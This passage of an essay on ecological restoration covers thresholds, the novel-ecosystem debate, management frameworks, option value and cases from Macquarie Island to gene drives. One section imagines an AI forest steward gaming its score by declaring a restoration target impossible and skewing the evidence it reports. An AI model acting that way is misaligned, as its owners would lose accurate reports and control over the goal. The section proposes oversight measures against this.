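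Measurements from real lakes are harder to interpret. The Resilience Alliance, a network of researchers, describes Shagawa Lake in Minnesota, where a treatment plant cut the outside supply of phosphorus by 80 per cent from 1973. Eight years later the bottom water still lacked oxygen, because the sediment kept releasing phosphorus. This could be hysteresis or slow recovery, which would look the same after eight years. Carpenter later studied a lake surrounded by over-fertilised soil and concluded that its condition was not reversible "unless there are substantial changes in soil management", according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium*. Recovery therefore depends on how farmers manage the soil, a condition the headline leaves out.

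Some ecosystems have more than one threshold. Bestelmeyer (2006) described grassland where heavy grazing lets shrubs take over. At first, people can bring the grass back by reducing the grazing and removing the shrubs. But the bare soil between the shrubs erodes, and eventually so much is lost that clearing shrubs and sowing grass no longer works. If a manager spends ten years deciding whether the shrub takeover is reversible, the soil may erode past this second threshold in the meantime.

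### Does "cannot" mean "will not pay"?

Murcia, Aronson and colleagues (2014), in *A critique of the ‘novel ecosystem’ concept*, attacked the idea one premise at a time. (James Aronson had been a co-author of the 2006 paper that introduced it to restorers.)

Critics of the novel ecosystem concept first disputed that such ecosystems are everywhere. That claim relied on a coarse world map of roads, settlements and other signs of people, and many places look better when examined in more detail. Colombia, for instance, gained nearly 17,000 square kilometres of forest between 2000 and 2010. The critics also doubted that climate change makes new ecosystems unavoidable, citing a model in which 75 to 83 per cent of the biomes in the tropical Andes stayed the same. The model is weaker support than it seems, because a biome is a broad category, such as cloud forest, and could lose many species and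 still be classified the same way.

Murcia's group questioned whether novel ecosystems persist. If warming and invasions created a new mix of species, the same forces will presumably keep changing it, and nobody had shown that the new mix was more stable than the old one. This is a fair objection to calling an ecosystem novel after a few years of observation.

The critics mainly objected to the idea of an irreversible threshold. They argued that an ecosystem that has crossed a threshold may still be able to return, that few researchers had the long records needed to detect a threshold, and that restorers had often succeeded in places that seemed hopeless. Starting in 1992, crews at Lanphere Dunes in California dug European beachgrass out of an 11-hectare trial area by hand. Within five years the beachgrass was gone, and native plants spread. It still reinvades from outside, so crews return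 every year to pull up new plants. At Hilo, people faced a similar burden and changed the restoration target. The critics concluded that the obstacle to restoration is often "its cost, and the political will to commit to such a cost". A society may decide not to pay, but in their view it should not then claim that restoration is ecologically impossible.

They also feared that companies would use the label as a "license to trash" land and avoid paying for repairs. The essay *"Novel ecosystems" are a Trojan horse for conservation*, first published in Ensia, gives an example from Colombia. A sugarcane grower who had illegally cleared forest to the edge of a river defended himself by saying that scientists now favoured useful new ecosystems over restoring damaged ones, a misreading that was easy to make and worked in his favour. Other landowners then boycotted a government project to replant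 the riverbanks.

Hobbs, Higgs and Harris (2014) replied that the critique misrepresented their views and used evidence selectively. But in a longer paper the same year, Hobbs and his co-authors conceded that ecologists had found it hard to demonstrate thresholds in all but a few land ecosystems, and that nobody had yet tested whether novel ecosystems resist restoration.

The critics' strongest claim was that "No proof of ecological thresholds that would prevent restoration has ever been demonstrated". Bestelmeyer (2015), in *Land Ecology Essay II*, argued instead that nobody had shown such restoration to be possible where soil had eroded or invaders were everywhere. His example was black grama, a valuable grass that dominated parts of New Mexico's Chihuahuan Desert until the early twentieth century. Where people killed the invading shrubs with herbicide, other native grasses came back instead.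 Elsewhere, an introduced lovegrass grew after sowing, and in a third area several wet years allowed other grasses to grow on eroded dunes. All three areas had plenty of grass and fairly stable soil, but attempts to bring back black grama had failed.

Each side was asking the other to prove its case. The critics' standard is almost impossible to meet, because after any failure someone can say that more money or a better method would have worked. Hallett, Standish and colleagues (2013) point out at least one clear exception in *Towards a conceptual framework for novel ecosystems*, which is that nobody can restore an extinct species. But Bestelmeyer's standard also has a problem, because it would have ruled out most successful restorations the year before someone first managed them.

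Miller and Bestelmeyer (2016), in *What's wrong with novel ecosystems, really?*, agreed with critics that ecologists can't predict thresholds well and that reversibility often depends on cost and public support. They therefore called a novel ecosystem "not an alternate state but a decision", and advised managers to treat alteration as a matter of degree instead of looking for the boundary between hybrid and novel. This position accepts most of the critics' factual claims. It also keeps the focus on what people can still do when they can't restore the past, which Miller and Bestelmeyer (2017), in *What the novel ecosystem concept provides*, thought was the most useful part of the concept.

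If the label records a decision, people can ask who made it and why. In *Grappling with the social dimensions of novel ecosystems*, Backstrom, Garrard and colleagues (2018) wanted managers to state their aims before comparing options. They applied this approach to a set of reserves beside a new housing estate at Craigieburn, near Melbourne. Chilean needle-grass, a highly invasive weed, covers part of the land, and the endangered golden sun moth lives in it. A vulnerable native grass grows in a disused quarry. The managers wanted to protect rare species and Indigenous heritage, prevent fires, keep costs down and make the place attractive to house buyers. A rule to remove every weed would have destroyed some of the moth's habitat. Stating the aims first exposes this conflict, but managers can only compare the options that someone thinks of. If they never assessed gradually replacing the needle-grass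 with native grasses that the moth can also use, they would not find out whether they had to choose between removing the weed and protecting the moth.

Bestelmeyer also argued that setting a new goal for land can protect it, whereas critics worried that doing so would lead to neglect. Developers look for land that people have given up on, and the owner of an eroded range seen only as "degraded" has little reason to refuse a solar farm or a crop. Deciding to manage the range for the wildlife it still has may keep it wild. Both effects probably occur, but the Colombian grower is evidence only for the one the critics feared.

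### How much comes back

Syntheses of many projects give some idea of which side is closer to the truth. The critics cited one by José Rey Benayas and colleagues (2009), in which 89 restoration projects had recovered on average to 80 to 86 per cent of the level of undamaged sites. The critics also credited the projects with improvements of 125 to 144 per cent over degraded land, but those figures are the restored level as a percentage of the degraded level. The synthesis reported gains of 25 and 44 per cent. In another synthesis, 621 restored and newly created wetlands had reached about 75 per cent of reference values after 50 to 100 years.

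David Moreno-Mateos, one of the critics, later led a larger study, *Anthropogenic ecosystem disturbance and the recovery debt* (2017). It used data from 3,035 plots around the world to estimate what ecosystems lack while they recover. In an average year of recovery, they had 46 to 51 per cent fewer organisms and 27 to 33 per cent less species diversity than reference sites. They also cycled 32 to 42 per cent less carbon and 31 to 41 per cent less nitrogen. Even a forest that eventually recovers fully will have had these deficits for decades.

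In *Restoration and repair of Earth's damaged ecosystems* (2018), Holly Jones, Moreno-Mateos and colleagues examined 400 studies of recovery from large disturbances such as logging, farming and oil spills. Most ecosystems were recovering, but few had recovered fully, and progress slowed over time. Actively restored sites recovered no faster or more completely than sites where people only stopped the damage. The team urged caution about this result because few studies had compared the two approaches at the same site. Restorers may also choose the worst sites, which would make their work look less effective than it is.

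These figures support both the critics' claim that ruined places can improve a great deal and Hobbs's claim that full return is rare. They don't show how many sites have crossed a threshold that prevents further recovery, because a wetland at 75 per cent may have stopped recovering or may need another century. The slowing of recovery matters most to a manager, because bringing back all of the original species may cost far more than bringing back 80 per cent of them. Someone who declares "restoration" impossible should therefore say how much restoration they mean.

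Assessments differ even for showcase successes. In a 2014 critique, Murcia's group praised the American company Alcoa for returning native plants to the jarrah forest that it mines for bauxite in Western Australia. In 2024, Tristan Campbell and colleagues, including Kingsley Dixon, a co-author of the 2014 critique, gave Alcoa's restored forest two stars on the five-star system from the restoration standards.

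A long enough experiment can distinguish a stuck ecosystem from one that is recovering slowly. *Does restoring apex predators to food webs restore ecosystems?* (2024) reports a 20-year experiment by N. Thompson Hobbs (not the Hobbs of the novel-ecosystem papers) and colleagues on small streams in northern Yellowstone National Park. People had killed off the park's wolves by the 1920s. Elk then browsed the streamside willows heavily, and beavers, which need willows for food and building, largely disappeared. Without beaver dams, the streams cut down into their beds, and the water table dropped below the reach of the willows' roots. The park brought back wolves in 1995 and 1996, and elk numbers later fell.

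The researchers fenced some plots against elk, built small dams beside others to raise the water, did both in a third group, and left the rest alone. After 20 years, willows with both a fence and a dam averaged more than 3.5 metres in height. Those with neither averaged less than 1.8 metres, although the wolves had been back for a quarter of a century. Reversing the original cause, the loss of the wolves, had not repaired the damage, which is what one would expect from the lake model.

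This result gives some support to both sides of the dispute. The threshold seems to be real, and a manager who only restored the wolves would have waited a long time for the willows to recover. But fences and dams brought the willows back, so the change was reversible, though it is unclear whether anyone will build dams along every small stream. Other researchers are more hopeful about wolves. William Ripple and colleagues (2025) calculated that willow crown volume at a different set of sites in the area had risen by about 1,500 per cent since 2001. Daniel MacNulty and colleagues replied that this figure came from a formula that estimates volume from height, which makes the reasoning partly circular.

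### Resist, accept or direct

Managers usually have to act before such disputes end. In 2014, Hobbs and colleagues published a flowchart to help them decide what to do. The manager first asks whether the ecosystem differs from its historical state and whether it would recover if left alone. If it wouldn't, the manager identifies the barriers to recovery and asks whether the changes are reversible. If they are, the ecosystem is hybrid, and the manager asks whether the barriers can be removed and at what cost. If they aren't, the ecosystem is novel, and the manager sets new goals, such as protecting particular species or keeping a function like clean water. If the cost or risk is too high, the manager changes the scope of the project and starts again. Researchers who applied the flowchart to the Galápagos highlands found that most of the altered vegetation had spread too far to control. They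 identified small patches of invasive grass and avocado that were still expanding, where early work could prevent a larger problem.

Unlike the flowchart, the Resist-Accept-Direct framework doesn't depend on knowing what is reversible. Staff of the US National Park Service developed it with other agencies, and Gregor Schuurman and colleagues set it out in *Navigating ecological transformation* (2022). The framework assumes that an ecosystem is changing and gives managers three options. They can resist the change by working to keep or restore historical or currently acceptable conditions, accept it without trying to alter its course, or direct it towards a new state that people prefer.

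A manager who uses the framework can take the questions in this order:

1. Where is the ecosystem heading if nobody intervenes?
2. Can anyone hold it where it is, for how long, and at what yearly cost?
3. If so, do the people with a stake in the place want to pay for that?
4. If not, could they live with the state it is heading for?
5. If they couldn't, is there a better state within reach, and does anyone know enough to steer towards it?

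Accepting change in an ecosystem can be the right choice even where resisting it would work, for instance because the same money would save more elsewhere. Giving that reason is more honest than claiming that the ecosystem has crossed a threshold beyond which it can't be restored. But it also makes giving up easier, because nobody has to prove first that restoration is impossible.

The choice need not be permanent. Abigail Lynch and colleagues, in *RAD adaptive management for transforming ecosystems* (2022), joined the framework to adaptive management, in which managers monitor the results of each decision and revise it. They need to agree on the triggers for a change beforehand, because people who have spent years on a strategy are poor judges of whether it has failed. Here are some invented triggers for a lake where warming threatens a native fish:

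| Present strategy | Trigger | What the managers then do |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | Surveys find almost no young fish in four years out of five, despite full use of the agreed measures | Compare accepting with directing |
| Accept | An invader starts to spread from the lake to its neighbours | Reconsider resisting, at least at the outlet |
| Direct | The fish that managers introduced have not bred after six years | Stop stocking and review the target |

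In the first row, the words "despite full use of the agreed measures" matter most because without them a manager could meet the trigger by doing nothing.

Wisconsin faces this problem with walleye, a predatory fish that prefers cool water. Walleye are popular with anglers, and the Ojibwe have treaty rights to harvest them. In many lakes they now produce few young, while largemouth bass and their relatives thrive. Gretchen Hansen and colleagues (2017) projected that the share of lakes able to support natural walleye breeding would fall from 10 per cent to less than 4 per cent by mid-century. In *Resist-accept-direct (RAD) considerations for climate change adaptation in fisheries* (2022), Zachary Feiner and colleagues described how the state could apply the framework. Managers can resist by stocking young walleye or limiting the catch, accept that some lakes will lose them, or direct a lake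 towards a good bass fishery. Because the state has thousands of lakes, managers can take different approaches in different lakes.

In *Resisting ecosystem transformation through an intensive whole-lake fish removal experiment* (2022), Holly Embke and colleagues tested one way of resisting. They suspected that bass and sunfish were eating young walleye or competing with them. Over four years they removed well over 200,000 of these fish from McDermott Lake, in the north of the state, and compared it with a similar, untouched lake. Yellow perch became more common, but the walleye did not start producing more young. This doesn't prove that walleye can't recover there, since they may need more time, or something else, such as warmth, may be holding them back. But the state had to decide whether to pay for the same work in hundreds of lakes, and the result is a reason not to.

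### The mixed forest at Hilo

In the framework's terms, the team at Hilo resisted change for a decade and then began to direct it. For their second experiment, Liko Nā Pilina (roughly "budding new relationships"), they chose trees for their ecological functions.

The researchers first measured traits of many native and introduced species, such as leaf size and thickness, wood density and the nutrients in foliage. These traits affect how much shade a tree casts and how fast it takes up and releases carbon. The researchers then assembled four mixtures of ten species, two with slow carbon turnover and two with moderate turnover. Within each pair, one mixture contained species with similar traits, so that one could take over if another died, and the other contained species with different traits, so that together they would use more of the light and soil. They planted each mixture in four of the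 sixteen cleared plots. The introduced species included breadfruit and mango, which have long grown in Hawaiʻi without becoming invasive in such forests.

The closing canopy and lighter weeding that Ostertag described are encouraging, but we can't tell whether the introduced trees were responsible, because the only comparison plots received no planting. Dense planting with natives alone might have done some of the same good. Five years is also too short to know whether the native trees will reproduce under the new canopy. If they don't, people will have to keep replanting them, though the plots may still be worth having because they keep out weeds.

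The team later built the method into a program, the Restoring Ecosystem Services Tool, which managers elsewhere, such as in the Seychelles or Puerto Rico, could use to pick species whose traits suit their goals. But the tool matches species to functions, so a list of trees that cast deep shade and store carbon might include no native species unless the user asks for them. The researchers at Hilo asked for them because they had set out to save a native forest.

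### Who has to prove that a target is out of reach?

An AI steward would face the same choice, but it could also have an incentive to abandon the original target. Suppose its owners score it on how much of the target it has achieved. A forest that is 30 per cent of the way to an all-native target might be 90 per cent of the way to a mixed one. If the steward may declare the first target impossible and adopt the second, it can triple its score without changing the forest. Training could therefore teach it to declare targets impossible too readily, just as it could teach a steward to make overly pessimistic forecasts of what would have happened without it.

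The steward would also produce most of the evidence on whether restoration is still possible. It would decide how hard to weed and where to plant, and then report that weeding and planting had failed. Its owners would need a record of how much work it had done, like the Embke team's count of the fish they removed, and preferably a trial that someone else runs at an agreed level of effort.

Forbidding an AI steward from ever giving up on a restoration target would be no better than letting it give up on its own authority, because it might use resources that could have saved fifty hectares on one that can't be restored. The steward therefore needs a way to report that a target looks unreachable, without the power to act on that report.

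American water law has a procedure of this kind. States set goals for each river or lake, such as supporting fish or being safe for swimming. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's rules, a state that wants to drop a goal must show that it is unattainable for one of six listed reasons, which include natural conditions, dams, pollution that people can't remedy without doing more harm, and controls that would cause "substantial and widespread economic and social impact". The agency then approves or rejects the change. A state may not drop a goal that the water already meets, and it must check every three years whether new information shows that a dropped goal is attainable. Similarly, a government that wants the EU's exemption for changes caused by the climate must justify it.

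The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever would benefit from an easier goal, and someone else judges the case. The list of reasons also keeps cost separate from impossibility, as Murcia's group wanted. An AI steward could work under the same rule. It would tell the owners that restoring a forest would take 4,000 hours of weeding a year, indefinitely, rather than end the discussion by saying that nobody can restore it. The owners could then consider the work, and they may know of volunteers. An ecologist can check a claim that the soil has gone, but only the owners and the people who live with the result can say that restoration is too much work.

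Land can degrade further during a review, as Bestelmeyer's eroding grassland shows. While people consider the steward's case, the steward should keep preventing further loss, for example by holding the soil in place or protecting the last seed trees, even if it has stopped trying to reach the target. The owners should fund this work separately, so that neither the steward nor anyone else can win the argument by letting the forest get worse.

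## When is an irreversible intervention justified?

Holding the soil in place and protecting the last seed trees keeps a choice open while people argue about it. Other interventions can't be undone, such as releasing an insect that then breeds along a thousand kilometres of river. Waiting can also be irreversible, if a species dies out before better data arrive. In the 1970s, economists worked out how much it is worth paying to keep such a choice open. Conservationists have since made several decisions of this kind, and some of the results are known.

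### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in a separate paper the same year, considered choices such as whether to develop wild land. If the owners leave the land alone this year, they can still build next year, but if they build this year, they can't get the wild land back. Owners who expect to know more next year therefore have a reason to wait. Keeping the choice open has extra value, called option value, that a comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out.

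Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest version. Let θ stand for whatever the owners don't know now but will know next year. Next year's benefit is B(1, θ) if they develop the land and B(0, θ) if they don't. Owners who ignore the coming news pick whichever option is better on average. Owners who wait can pick the better option after they learn θ. The option value is the difference between the two:

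E[ max{ B(0, θ), B(1, θ) } ] − max{ E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)] }

where E is the average over what θ might turn out to be. The difference is never negative, because choosing the better option in each case can't do worse than choosing one option for all cases. The result doesn't assume that the owners dislike risk. But they do have to learn something by waiting, and Fisher points out that postponement would otherwise gain them nothing. The OECD accordingly lists three conditions for this kind of value, which are uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

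Suppose a government could release an insect to control an invasive weed. There is a 60 per cent chance that the insect will eat only the weed, an outcome worth +10, and a 40 per cent chance that it will also attack native plants, an outcome worth −10. Releasing it now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2 on average. A few years of cage tests would show which outcome to expect. If the tests go well, the government releases the insect but loses c because the weed has spread in the meantime. If they go badly, it never releases the insect and gets 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6(10 − c) on average.

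| Cost of the delay, c | Release now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6.0 | Wait |
| 3 | 2 | 4.2 | Wait |
| 6.7 | 2 | 2.0 | Equal |
| 9 | 2 | 0.6 | Release now |

If the delay costs nothing, the option value is 6 − 2 = 4, which is what the government saves by avoiding a 40 per cent chance of losing 10. Waiting is better as long as c is below about 6.7.

An approaching extinction reverses this advice. Suppose the weed is smothering the last population of a rare plant, and saving that plant accounts for most of the release's value of 10. If the plant will probably be gone before the tests are finished, c might be 9. The government should then release the insect now, even though it still has a 40 per cent chance of doing harm. Waiting is also irreversible here, so an analysis that counts only the release as irreversible will give the wrong answer.

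The tests also have to be accurate. If they give the right answer only 80 per cent of the time, the government will sometimes release a harmful insect and sometimes reject a safe one. Waiting is then worth 4 − 0.56c, so it is the better choice only while c is below about 3.6. Some facts can be learned only after a release, when the insect encounters plants and weather that the cage tests left out. A manager can sometimes learn these from a small trial, provided that the insect can be kept from spreading beyond it.

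### Cats and rabbits on Macquarie Island

Macquarie Island belongs to Tasmania and lies about halfway between New Zealand and Antarctica. Cats had reached it by about 1815, and sealers brought rabbits some sixty years later. A study in the 1970s estimated that the cats were killing 60,000 seabirds a year. Rangers began eradicating the cats in 1998 and removed the last one in 2000. Rabbit numbers had been low since rangers began spreading the myxoma virus in 1978, but after the cats were gone the rabbits multiplied and stripped hillsides of vegetation.

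Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009), in *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island*, blamed the removal of the cats. They combined rabbit counts, surveys of vegetation plots and satellite images. In their press release, reproduced in innovations-report's *While the cat's away*, they estimated that nearly 40 per cent of the island's area had changed. They put the cost of further conservation work at more than 24 million Australian dollars and told other agencies to plan for indirect effects.

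In *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*, Dowding, Murphy and colleagues answered that there was little evidence the cats had ever controlled the rabbits effectively. Rabbits had established themselves on an island full of cats, and both were abundant in the 1970s. By the first study's estimate, the cats could eat between 4,000 and 13,700 rabbits a year, but 2,000 female rabbits could produce nearly 40,000 young. The critics thought the rabbit increase probably had several causes, including the loss of the cats, the weather and plentiful food after twenty years of regrowth, but they stressed the decline in releases of the virus. Its supply became irregular in 1999. The last batch, made in October 2000, expired in 2002, and rangers used what remained over smaller and smaller areas until 2006. The original models treated the virus as either present or absent, so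 they could not account for this decline.

In their reply, *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*, Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues reran the models with the number of rabbits that rangers had shot with virus-soaked pellets each year. Cat removal still accounted for about 20,000 extra rabbits on one set of counts and 40,000 on another. Their coefficients imply that the island had roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times as many rabbits without cats as with them. They also argued that rabbits first became established despite the cats because the early cats had plenty of seabirds to eat.

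The reply shows that the cats probably helped control the rabbits, but not how much. The models covered at most sixteen years, the cats disappeared just as the virus supply faltered, and the researchers had to assume that the virus did almost nothing after 2002. Dowding and colleagues also object that two possible controls on rabbits ended at the same time, so nobody can now separate their effects.

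Both sides thought the cats had to be removed, so the practical dispute was over timing. Waiting until rangers could remove every pest together would have avoided the surge of rabbits. Dowding and colleagues say that no method existed for clearing rabbits or rodents from an island that size when the cat programme began, and that the later expense would have arisen anyway. They also say the managers had foreseen a rise in rabbits and budgeted for the virus. Bergstrom and colleagues found only one sentence in the plan about such a rise, and thought that managers who took the possibility seriously would have prepared other controls as soon as they heard that production of the virus would stop.

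The harm done by waiting is hard to judge, because the famous figure of 60,000 birds killed a year comes from a study of the early 1970s. By 1997 so few seabirds were left that the cats were living mainly on rabbits, so they would have killed far fewer than 60,000 birds in each further year of delay. But the colonies could recover only from the few birds that remained. Grey petrels bred on the island in 2000, for the first time in more than eighty years. The rangers' decision looks right on this evidence, though it would have been better with a backup method of rabbit control.

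The damage also turned out to be largely repairable. *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic* (Springer, 2016) describes how rangers removed the rabbits, rats and mice together. (Springer, who worked for the Tasmanian parks service, also co-wrote the critics' comment on the cats.) Helicopters began dropping poisoned bait in 2010, but bad weather stopped them after they covered about 8 per cent of the island. Searchers found nearly one carcass per baited hectare. Because of the deaths of other animals, the federal government ordered a review, which concluded that abandoning the project would do more harm than continuing.

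Before the second attempt, in 2011, the team released a different rabbit virus. It killed an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the rabbits, and their bodies rotted before the bait arrived, so scavenging birds had fewer poisoned rabbits to eat. Searchers then found 0.11 carcasses per hectare. Hunters with dogs killed the last 13 rabbits and kept searching until 2014, covering more than 92,000 kilometres. In the Australian Antarctic Division's *Macquarie Island’s astounding recovery, ten years on from rats, mice and rabbits*, the biologist Kris Carlyon describes walking through grass twice his height and says the giant petrel and skua populations, which lost birds to the bait, are returning to their former numbers.

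### The beetle that evolved

Rangers could count the rabbits and eventually remove them. Officials in the American West released an insect and relied on two safeguards to keep it in place, but they lost control of it within a few years.

Settlers planted tamarisk, a Eurasian shrub, for shade and to hold riverbanks, and it spread along many rivers in the American West. Managers blamed it for using too much water and crowding out willows, though later measurements suggested that it uses about as much water as the native trees. After years of tests, the US Department of Agriculture released an Asian leaf beetle in 2001 to strip the shrubs of their leaves. But the southwestern willow flycatcher, a small endangered bird, nests in tamarisk where the willows have gone. About a quarter of its known territories were where tamarisk dominated.

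The Department agreed not to release beetles within 200 miles of sites where flycatchers nested in tamarisk. The beetles also seemed unable to survive in most of the flycatchers' range, which lay south of about the 38th parallel. They came from northern China and used day length as their signal to go dormant. Summer days are shorter south of that line, so the beetles stopped feeding too early and starved before spring.

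In 2006, people moved beetles to St George in southern Utah, near flycatchers on the Virgin River. Two years later, the beetles were stripping leaves from trees that held nests, which exposes eggs and chicks to heat and predators. Dan Bean, Peter Dalin and Tom Dudley reported in 2012 that beetle populations had evolved to go dormant at shorter day lengths, which allowed them to spread south. Conservation groups sued in 2009, and the Department ended its release programme in 2010, but the beetles were already spreading on their own.

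Dudley and Bean defended biological control in a later paper, arguing that tamarisk burns easily and makes poor long-term habitat, and that managers could protect the flycatcher by planting willows before the beetles arrive. This is good advice for rivers that still flood. On many western rivers, however, dams prevent floods and hold back the water that willow seedlings need, so planting there may fail without extra water.

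The government had a strong case for waiting, by the reasoning of the insect example. Tamarisk had lined these rivers for decades, so a few more years of it would have done little more harm, and restorers could have used that time to establish willows near the nests. But a longer wait might not have revealed the beetles' ability to evolve. Researchers had tested which plants the beetles would eat, and their findings were largely right.

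### Removing a weed slowly

Managers deciding between waiting and acting can also act slowly. In the 1970s, the US Army Corps of Engineers planted Atlantic cordgrass in San Francisco Bay as part of a marsh restoration. It crossed with the native cordgrass, and the hybrids spread over open mudflats. They also grew tall and thick enough to shelter the California clapper rail, an endangered marsh bird that had lost most of its habitat to development. Crews began large-scale spraying in 2005 and removed most of the hybrid within a few years. Rail numbers fell by nearly half between 2005 and 2011, and federal wildlife officials then halted the removal at some sites.

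Adam Lampert and colleagues modelled the conflict in *Optimal approaches for balancing invasive species eradication and endangered species management* (2014). They looked for the best schedule of spending on removing the hybrid and planting native cordgrass, given the rail's need for cover. For either task alone, the best plan was to do it as fast as possible. To remove the hybrid while keeping the rail, the best plan was to work less intensively over a longer period, because native cordgrass grows slowly.

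For example, suppose a marsh has 100 hectares of the hybrid, and the rails need at least 60 hectares of tall grass. Native cordgrass takes four years to grow tall enough on cleared ground. If a crew clears everything in the first year, the rails have no cover until the fifth. If it clears 20 hectares a year, up to 80 hectares will be too short at once, leaving only 20 for the rails. If it clears 10 hectares a year, no more than 40 are ever too short, so the rails keep the 60 hectares they need, and the crew finishes clearing in ten years.

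Supporters of faster work objected that the surviving hybrids shed pollen and seed into cleared marshes throughout the delay. The model includes this spread in the cost c. They could also argue that the invasion had made the rails unusually numerous, so part of the decline only reversed that gain. Whether that excuses the loss depends on which baseline is used.

A slow schedule also lets the crew count the rails every year and stop clearing if their numbers fall, an advantage Fisher would recognise. A crew that clears the marsh in one season would discover a decline only after the work was done.

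### Moving a species before it is too late

Volpe, Higgs and colleagues (2024), in *Bionovelty and ecological restoration*, describe assisted colonisation as deliberately introducing a species beyond its native range to prevent its extinction. The case for doing this is that a species may be unable to follow the climate it needs as that climate shifts. A mountain plant, for example, may spread too slowly or have a city in its way.

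*Assisted Colonization and Rapid Climate Change* (Ove Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues, 2008) proposes a series of questions for managers deciding whether to move a species. The first is whether the species faces a high risk of decline or extinction as the climate changes. If it doesn't, ordinary conservation is enough. If it does, the manager asks whether people could move the species and get it established, and then whether the benefits outweigh the biological and economic costs. The paper rules out dramatic transfers, such as sending polar bears to Antarctica, and is mostly concerned with moves within the same broad region.

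In *Assisted colonization is not a viable conservation strategy* (2009), Anthony Ricciardi and Daniel Simberloff argued that nobody can answer the third question. Ecologists have a poor record of predicting what an introduced species will do, and its effects may take decades to appear. They compared assisted colonization to roulette and thought that the precautionary principle should rule it out. Short moves can also go wrong. In the 1960s, people introduced red squirrels to Newfoundland from the nearby mainland. The squirrels eat conifer cones, and the island's own form of red crossbill, a finch that depends on those cones, nearly disappeared.

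Jillian Mueller and Jessica Hellmann tried to measure the risk that species moved within a continent will become invasive in 2008. Of 468 invasive species in the United States, about 15 per cent had come from another part of the same continent, and fish and crustaceans stood out among them. Mueller and Hellmann concluded that moves within a continent were unlikely to create many new invaders, but that those few could do serious damage. Their figure is only indirect evidence, because it gives the share of invaders that came from the same continent, while a manager needs to know what share of the species that people move will become invaders.

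Martin Schlaepfer and colleagues replied to Ricciardi and Simberloff that managers have to weigh the risk of moving a species against the risk of leaving it where it is. This seems the right comparison, and its result depends on the species. Stephen Willis and colleagues moved two common British butterflies 35 and 65 kilometres beyond the northern edges of their ranges, and both populations were still there eight years later. These moves carried little risk because the butterflies were already spreading north. But that also meant they had little need of help, so the experiment is better evidence on whether such moves are feasible than on whether a rare species should be moved.

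With some animals, managers can run a reversible trial before committing to an introduction. In 2016, Australian researchers released 24 young western swamp tortoises well south of the tiny area near Perth where the species survives. The tortoises carried radio transmitters and take many years to mature, so the team could have recaptured them if the trial had gone badly. Managers could not recover crayfish or a wind-blown weed this way.

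### Gene drives and the 2025 votes

A gene drive is a piece of genetic material that an animal passes to more than the usual half of its offspring. In the best-known design, it copies itself from one chromosome onto the matching one, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. Conservationists might use a drive to make an island's invasive rats infertile, or to stop mosquitoes from carrying the malaria that kills Hawaiian birds.

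The arithmetic shows why a small release may not be a small trial. If p is the share of gene copies that carry the drive, and if copying is perfect and carriers breed as well as other animals, the share in the next generation is

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)²

The drive's share rises from 1 per cent to about 47 per cent after six generations and 92 per cent after eight. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at about 1 per cent. Real drives copy themselves less perfectly, carriers may breed less well, and resistance can evolve, so many would spread more slowly or die out. Charleston Noble and colleagues (2019) designed a self-limiting version, the daisy chain, in which each element drives only the next. Nothing drives the first element, so it dwindles, and the others then lose their advantage in turn. If this works in the wild, it would preserve some of the option value that an unlimited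 drive destroys. Volpe and colleagues object more generally that other species have not had a long period of trial and error in which to evolve alongside engineered organisms.

In October 2025, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose more than 1,500 members include governments, conservation groups and Indigenous peoples' organisations, voted on two rival approaches to synthetic biology. In this debate, the term covers engineered organisms generally, including gene drives.

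The members first voted on a policy, which they approved on 14 October (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025*, 2025). IUCN (2025) describes the policy as a framework for judging each use separately and with precaution, and says it neither supports nor opposes the technology. It lists possible benefits, such as restoring lost genetic diversity, and risks, such as chains of unintended ecological effects. Revive & Restore, which promotes genetic tools in conservation, reported that 88 per cent voted for the policy.

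The next day members considered the stricter proposal. The draft text of IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025) asked members not to consider releasing modified wild organisms that can reproduce and spread until a later congress decided otherwise, but it allowed contained research to continue. Its stated reason was that such engineering "is irreversible, and leads to unforeseeable impacts over space and time". More than 90 organisations had backed a moratorium under the slogan that nature has no "undo button", according to GMWatch's *No “undo button” for nature* (2025). Members amended the motion and then rejected it, by a single vote according to GMWatch (2025), a site that campaigns against genetic engineering.

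A moratorium would have kept more choices open than a release, because members could have lifted it at the next congress. But they usually meet every four years, and a bird that is losing its last forest to malaria may not survive that long. The draft also treated all such engineering as irreversible, although a coral bred to tolerate heat, a self-limiting gene drive and an unlimited one differ greatly in how far they could spread. Judging each use separately can account for these differences, but the people judging each release may never consider the combined effects of dozens of releases, which Volpe and colleagues expect to be hard to track.

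Governments then took up the subject under the Convention on Biological Diversity, which is a treaty, unlike IUCN's policy. *Amid concurrence and disagreement over various issues, SBSTTA28 ends in Nairobi* (Chauhan, 2026) reported mixed consensus on synthetic biology at the preparatory talks. The full conference, which ended in Yerevan on 31 October 2026, adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of modified organisms (Convention on Biological Diversity, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature*, 2026).

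### Precaution or expected value?

Supporters of the moratorium appealed to the precautionary principle, as Ricciardi and Simberloff had done over assisted colonisation. The version most governments have accepted, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, is that a lack of full certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Both sides can use this wording. Opponents of gene drives can argue that the damage is the spread of the drive and the measure is a ban, while supporters of gene drives can argue that the damage is the loss of seabirds to rats and that the drive may be the measure.

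A stricter version is to avoid the option with the worst possible outcome. In the insect example, this would rule out the release even if it had a 99 per cent chance of success. But if the weed is about to wipe out a rare plant, the worst outcome of either choice is the loss of native species, and the rule no longer gives a clear answer. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing.

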